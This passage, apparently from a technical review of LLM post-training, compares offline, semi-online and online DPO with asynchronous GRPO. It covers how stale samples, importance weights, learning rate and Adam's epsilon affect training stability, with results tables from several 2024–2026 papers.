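| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. The standard errors, about 1.2 points on Math500 and 5 on AMC23, come from sampling 50 answers to each problem. They leave out variation between training runs, so the small differences among the last four rows mean little.

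Stale responses may not fully explain the gap between offline DPO and the rest. The semi-online and online runs updated the reference model together with the copy that wrote the responses, while the offline run kept the starting model as its reference. At the same beta of 0.1, the semi-online and online runs could therefore move further from the starting model.

The open-ended task avoids this problem because the reference model stayed frozen in every run. Lanchantin and colleagues took 1,000 real user prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses to each. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard:

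| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

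(The column headings in the original table are in the wrong order, as a later table in the same paper makes clear.)

Offline DPO fell much further behind here than in mathematics. Repetition may explain part of the gap. With 32 prompts per update, 1,500 updates go through the 1,000 prompts about 48 times, and an offline run can reuse the same responses each time.

An interval of 100 updates, or about three passes over the prompts, was too unstable on this task, although it had worked in mathematics. But beta was also 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the optimizer was configured differently. How old responses can get before training becomes unstable therefore seems to depend on the task and the settings. The harm also doesn't simply increase with age, because offline DPO never refreshes its responses and still produced a usable model. This may be because Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint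 with the best validation reward, which can hide a later collapse.

Semi-online training is attractive mainly because it saves time. The copy of the model that writes responses doesn't change between refreshes, so it can answer all the prompts for each interval in parallel while training continues.

### Divergence with fresh samples

Training on fresh responses could still be unstable. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on mathematics with a frozen reference model, the responses became extremely short and the validation reward dropped. Early in training, the model's short solutions were more often correct than its long ones, so the chosen responses tended to be shorter, and an unstable run could take this preference for short responses to an extreme. Updating the reference model prevented the collapse, while faster training made it more likely.

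They also report that DPO runs often diverged suddenly, and that a larger *epsilon* in the Adam optimizer made this less common. Adam changes each parameter by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ a running average of the gradient and $\hat v$ a running average of its square. Epsilon is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradient stays constant at $g$, the size of each step is $\eta\,|g|/(|g|+\epsilon)$. The table gives this as a share of the learning rate.

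| Gradient | Epsilon $10^{-8}$ | Epsilon $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 100% | 99% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 100% | 50% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 99% | 1% |

When Adam's epsilon is small, a gradient of one millionth moves a parameter almost as far as a gradient of one hundredth. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that where the loss is nearly flat, most of what Adam magnifies is noise. This would matter particularly for DPO, because DPO reduces the weight on pairs that the policy already separates, and Adam largely cancels that reduction. A larger epsilon lets the updates shrink with the gradients. It also slows learning, which a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping can offset.

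The experiments used an optimizer epsilon of $10^{-4}$ for mathematics and $10^{-8}$ for the open-ended task, where clipping was ten times stricter. The advice comes from experience with tuning, not a controlled comparison, and the paper does not report how many runs failed. But if changing an optimizer constant can prevent divergence on the same data, the age of the data cannot be the only cause.

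Lanchantin and colleagues found that adding a supervised term to raise the probability of the chosen response did not help semi-online or online DPO on mathematics. They attribute this to limited likelihood displacement, since the chosen responses had not lost much probability in the first place.

### Why old samples make GRPO updates noisy

The most detailed evidence on delay comes from GRPO, which learns from rewards for single responses rather than from preference pairs. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that writing the responses takes over 70% of training time in this kind of reinforcement learning, and that the longest responses can be more than 20 times the median length. If every update waits for the slowest response, most of the hardware sits idle. To avoid this, *asynchronous* training lets one group of processors write responses while another updates the model, so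 the model always learns from a slightly older version's responses. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues brought this approach to human-feedback training in *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024).

GRPO corrects for the age of responses with importance weights, the ratios of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the version that generated it. These ratios have no upper limit, so a few tokens that the old version rarely generated can dominate an update (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*). Standard GRPO limits the ratio's influence to a fixed range around 1. With old data, a narrow range discards much of the batch and a wide one admits extreme weights, so a range that suits fresh data may need retuning.

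Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the problem with the *effective sample size*:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the importance weight of response $i$. If eight responses all have a weight of 1, the ESS is 8. If one has a weight of 20 and the other seven have 0.5, it is 1.4. The variance of the gradient is roughly inversely proportional to the ESS, so it would be almost six times as high in the second case.

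Long responses make this worse, because the token ratios multiply. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a very large batch, the ESS is then 78% of the batch size for 100-token responses, 8% for 1,000-token responses and 0.005% for 4,000-token responses.

When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with a delay of 10 updates, the effective sample size (ESS) collapsed first. Then the divergence between the model that wrote the responses and the model being trained rose sharply, and accuracy dropped sharply. Capping the importance weights at 8 delayed the collapse longer than the other caps and filters they tried, but did not prevent it. In a task with long responses and up to five tool calls each, a delay of only two updates caused collapse.

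Their remedy, VCPO (variance controlled policy optimization), keeps the old samples but makes smaller updates. It multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the ESS to its on-policy value. If the ESS falls to a ninth of that value, the learning rate falls to a third. VCPO also subtracts from the rewards a baseline chosen to minimize the variance of the weighted gradient.

| Task | Delay | Fresh samples: accuracy, GPU-hours | VCPO: accuracy, GPU-hours |
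|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4%, 143 | 41.9%, 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0%, 134 | 71.6%, 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7%, 420 | 27.8%, 169 |

In a stress test, VCPO stayed stable with a delay of 128 updates and matched training on fresh samples. The data in that test was far more off-policy than the data that made ordinary methods collapse, so the damage depends on both the age of the samples and how training uses them.

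Fresh responses can also be mismatched if they are generated at a different numerical precision. Fakoor and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base at 16-bit precision but generated fresh responses at 8-bit precision to save time, and the rounding slightly changed every token's probability. By iteration 30, GRPO had fallen below the untrained model on all five benchmarks. P3O, the method they tested against it, stayed above the untrained model. P3O tightens its cap on the weights when the ESS falls and penalizes distance from the model that generated the text. This suggests that the gap between the two distributions matters more than the number of updates between them.

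### Delay multiplied by learning rate

How far a policy moves in ten updates depends on the learning rate, so the effect of a delay should depend on it too. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* with Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on competition mathematics. The model that wrote the responses received new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table shows how many updates each run lasted before its reward dropped abruptly. The numbers were the same for both model sizes.

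| Refresh interval | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

The product of the refresh interval and the learning rate separates the stable runs from those that collapsed. All runs with a product of up to $1.6\times10^{-6}$ were stable, and all runs with a product of $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. In longer tests of the 3B model at an interval of 32, runs with products of up to $2.56\times10^{-6}$ were stable for about 1,400 updates.

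Older samples narrowed the range of safe learning rates. This is the clearest evidence that off-policy data can make training more sensitive to a hyperparameter, although it comes from a reward-based method and the grid did not include fresh samples.

Song and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound on the error that old samples introduce into the average update:

$$\|\text{error}\|\le C\,k\,\eta$$

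Here $k$ is the number of updates since the last refresh, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $C$ depends on the model and the loss. The bound rises with every update and returns to zero at each refresh. It limits only the size of the error. A collapse also requires the error to keep pushing the policy in the direction it is already moving, which is an assumption of a separate simplified model.

Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse depended only on the learning rate, and the product of the two was always $3.2\times10^{-5}$. The exact agreement partly reflects coarse measurement, because a collapse could be recorded only at a refresh. With an interval of 32, the earliest it could be recorded was after 32 updates. For Qwen3-8B at an interval of 16, the product was twice as large.

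A lower learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it. At an interval of 32, cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ extended the run from 32 updates to 320. A team that stopped after 200 updates would have called the setting stable. Unstable runs of the 3B model could also improve at first, so a rising score did not prove that a run was stable.

Most settings were run with one seed, but the 3B model at an interval of 32 was run with three. At each of the four learning rates, all three runs collapsed at the same recorded time, so chance had little influence on whether or when a run failed in these settings.

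### Successive updates in the same direction

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate at $10^{-6}$ and varied only the delay. With Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO on fresh samples converged, while runs with delays of 8, 16 and 32 updates collapsed after about 220, 150 and 130 updates. Longer delays thus led to earlier collapse, which conflicts with Song and colleagues' finding that the interval does not affect when collapse occurs. Any simple rule linking delay to time of collapse may hold only within one setup.

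Xu and colleagues trace the instability to the direction of the updates. The cosine similarity between consecutive gradients stayed close to zero with fresh samples but rose and fluctuated with old ones. When it rises, several updates in a row can push the policy the same way before new samples reflect the effect. At a delay of 8, the similarity jumped near step 180, about 40 updates before the collapse. Song and colleagues found it less useful as a warning, because in runs near the stability boundary it stayed low until shortly before the reward dropped.

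GAC (gradient alignment control) adjusts each update according to this similarity. It leaves the update unchanged if the similarity is below 0.05, shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one if it is between 0.05 and 0.3, and skips the update if it is above 0.3. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Fresh samples | Delay of 16, GRPO | Delay of 16, GAC |
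|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.9% | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |

With a delay of 16 updates, ordinary GRPO scored 3.5 to 7.4 points lower, and GAC recovered nearly all of that loss. GAC also remained stable at every delay tested, from 4 to 32 updates. Xu and colleagues conclude that aligned gradients, and not distribution mismatch alone, are the main cause of the instability. Their intervention supports a causal role for aligned gradients, but shrinking and skipping updates also makes the policy change more slowly, much like a lower learning rate. The runs used an Adam epsilon of $10^{-8}$, so a larger value might have helped here too.

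### Delays that cost almost nothing

Lu and colleagues found much less harm. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with samples up to 2 or up to 8 model versions old, using GRPO and several methods designed for old samples. After about 400 steps, accuracy was close to that of training on fresh samples, slightly higher on two benchmarks and slightly lower on a third. Plain GRPO already performed well.

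The contrast with Song and colleagues is sharp. Their Qwen3-8B run, on nearly the same training problems, collapsed after 64 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and an average delay of 7.5 updates. Lu and colleagues list the same learning rate. Several details of the setups could explain the different outcomes:

| | How old the samples are | Treatment of importance weights | Result for GRPO-style training |
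|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | From 0 up to the interval minus 1, then reset | Standard clipping | Collapse above a certain product of interval and learning rate |
| Xu and colleagues | Always the full delay | Standard clipping | Collapse at 8, 16 and 32 |
| Huang and colleagues | At most the stated delay | Capped at 8 per response | Collapse at 10 to 12, or at 2 with tools |
| Lu and colleagues | At most the stated delay | Standard clipping, plus a cap on the mismatch between the writing and training software | No clear loss at 2 or 8 |

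Lu and colleagues apply their limit to each sample, counting from the model version that began generating it. Many samples may be much fresher than the limit requires, and a newer version can finish a response that an older one started. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first 20 steps. Their configuration lists a single seed, and they smoothed the accuracy curves, so small drops in accuracy would be hard to see.

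Large delays may also be unnecessary in practice. In one hardware configuration, Lu and colleagues increased speed by 28% with a delay limit of 1 and by 64% with a limit of 2. Higher limits brought no further gain.

### Whether DPO tolerates older samples than GRPO

Semi-online DPO seems to tolerate much more delay than GRPO. In the mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, an interval of 100 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ give a product of $10^{-4}$, about 40 times the highest product at which Song and colleagues saw a stable GRPO run. This may be because DPO has no importance weights, so a single old response cannot dominate an update as it can in GRPO. The comparison is rough because the DPO runs also used a larger model, a larger Adam epsilon and a regularly updated reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on fresh samples.

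DPO also has no importance weights to correct for the age of preference pairs, so old pairs can still do harm by lowering the probability of responses that the policy no longer writes. Lanchantin and colleagues report results at only one learning rate per task, so they do not show whether longer refresh intervals also require lower learning rates in DPO.
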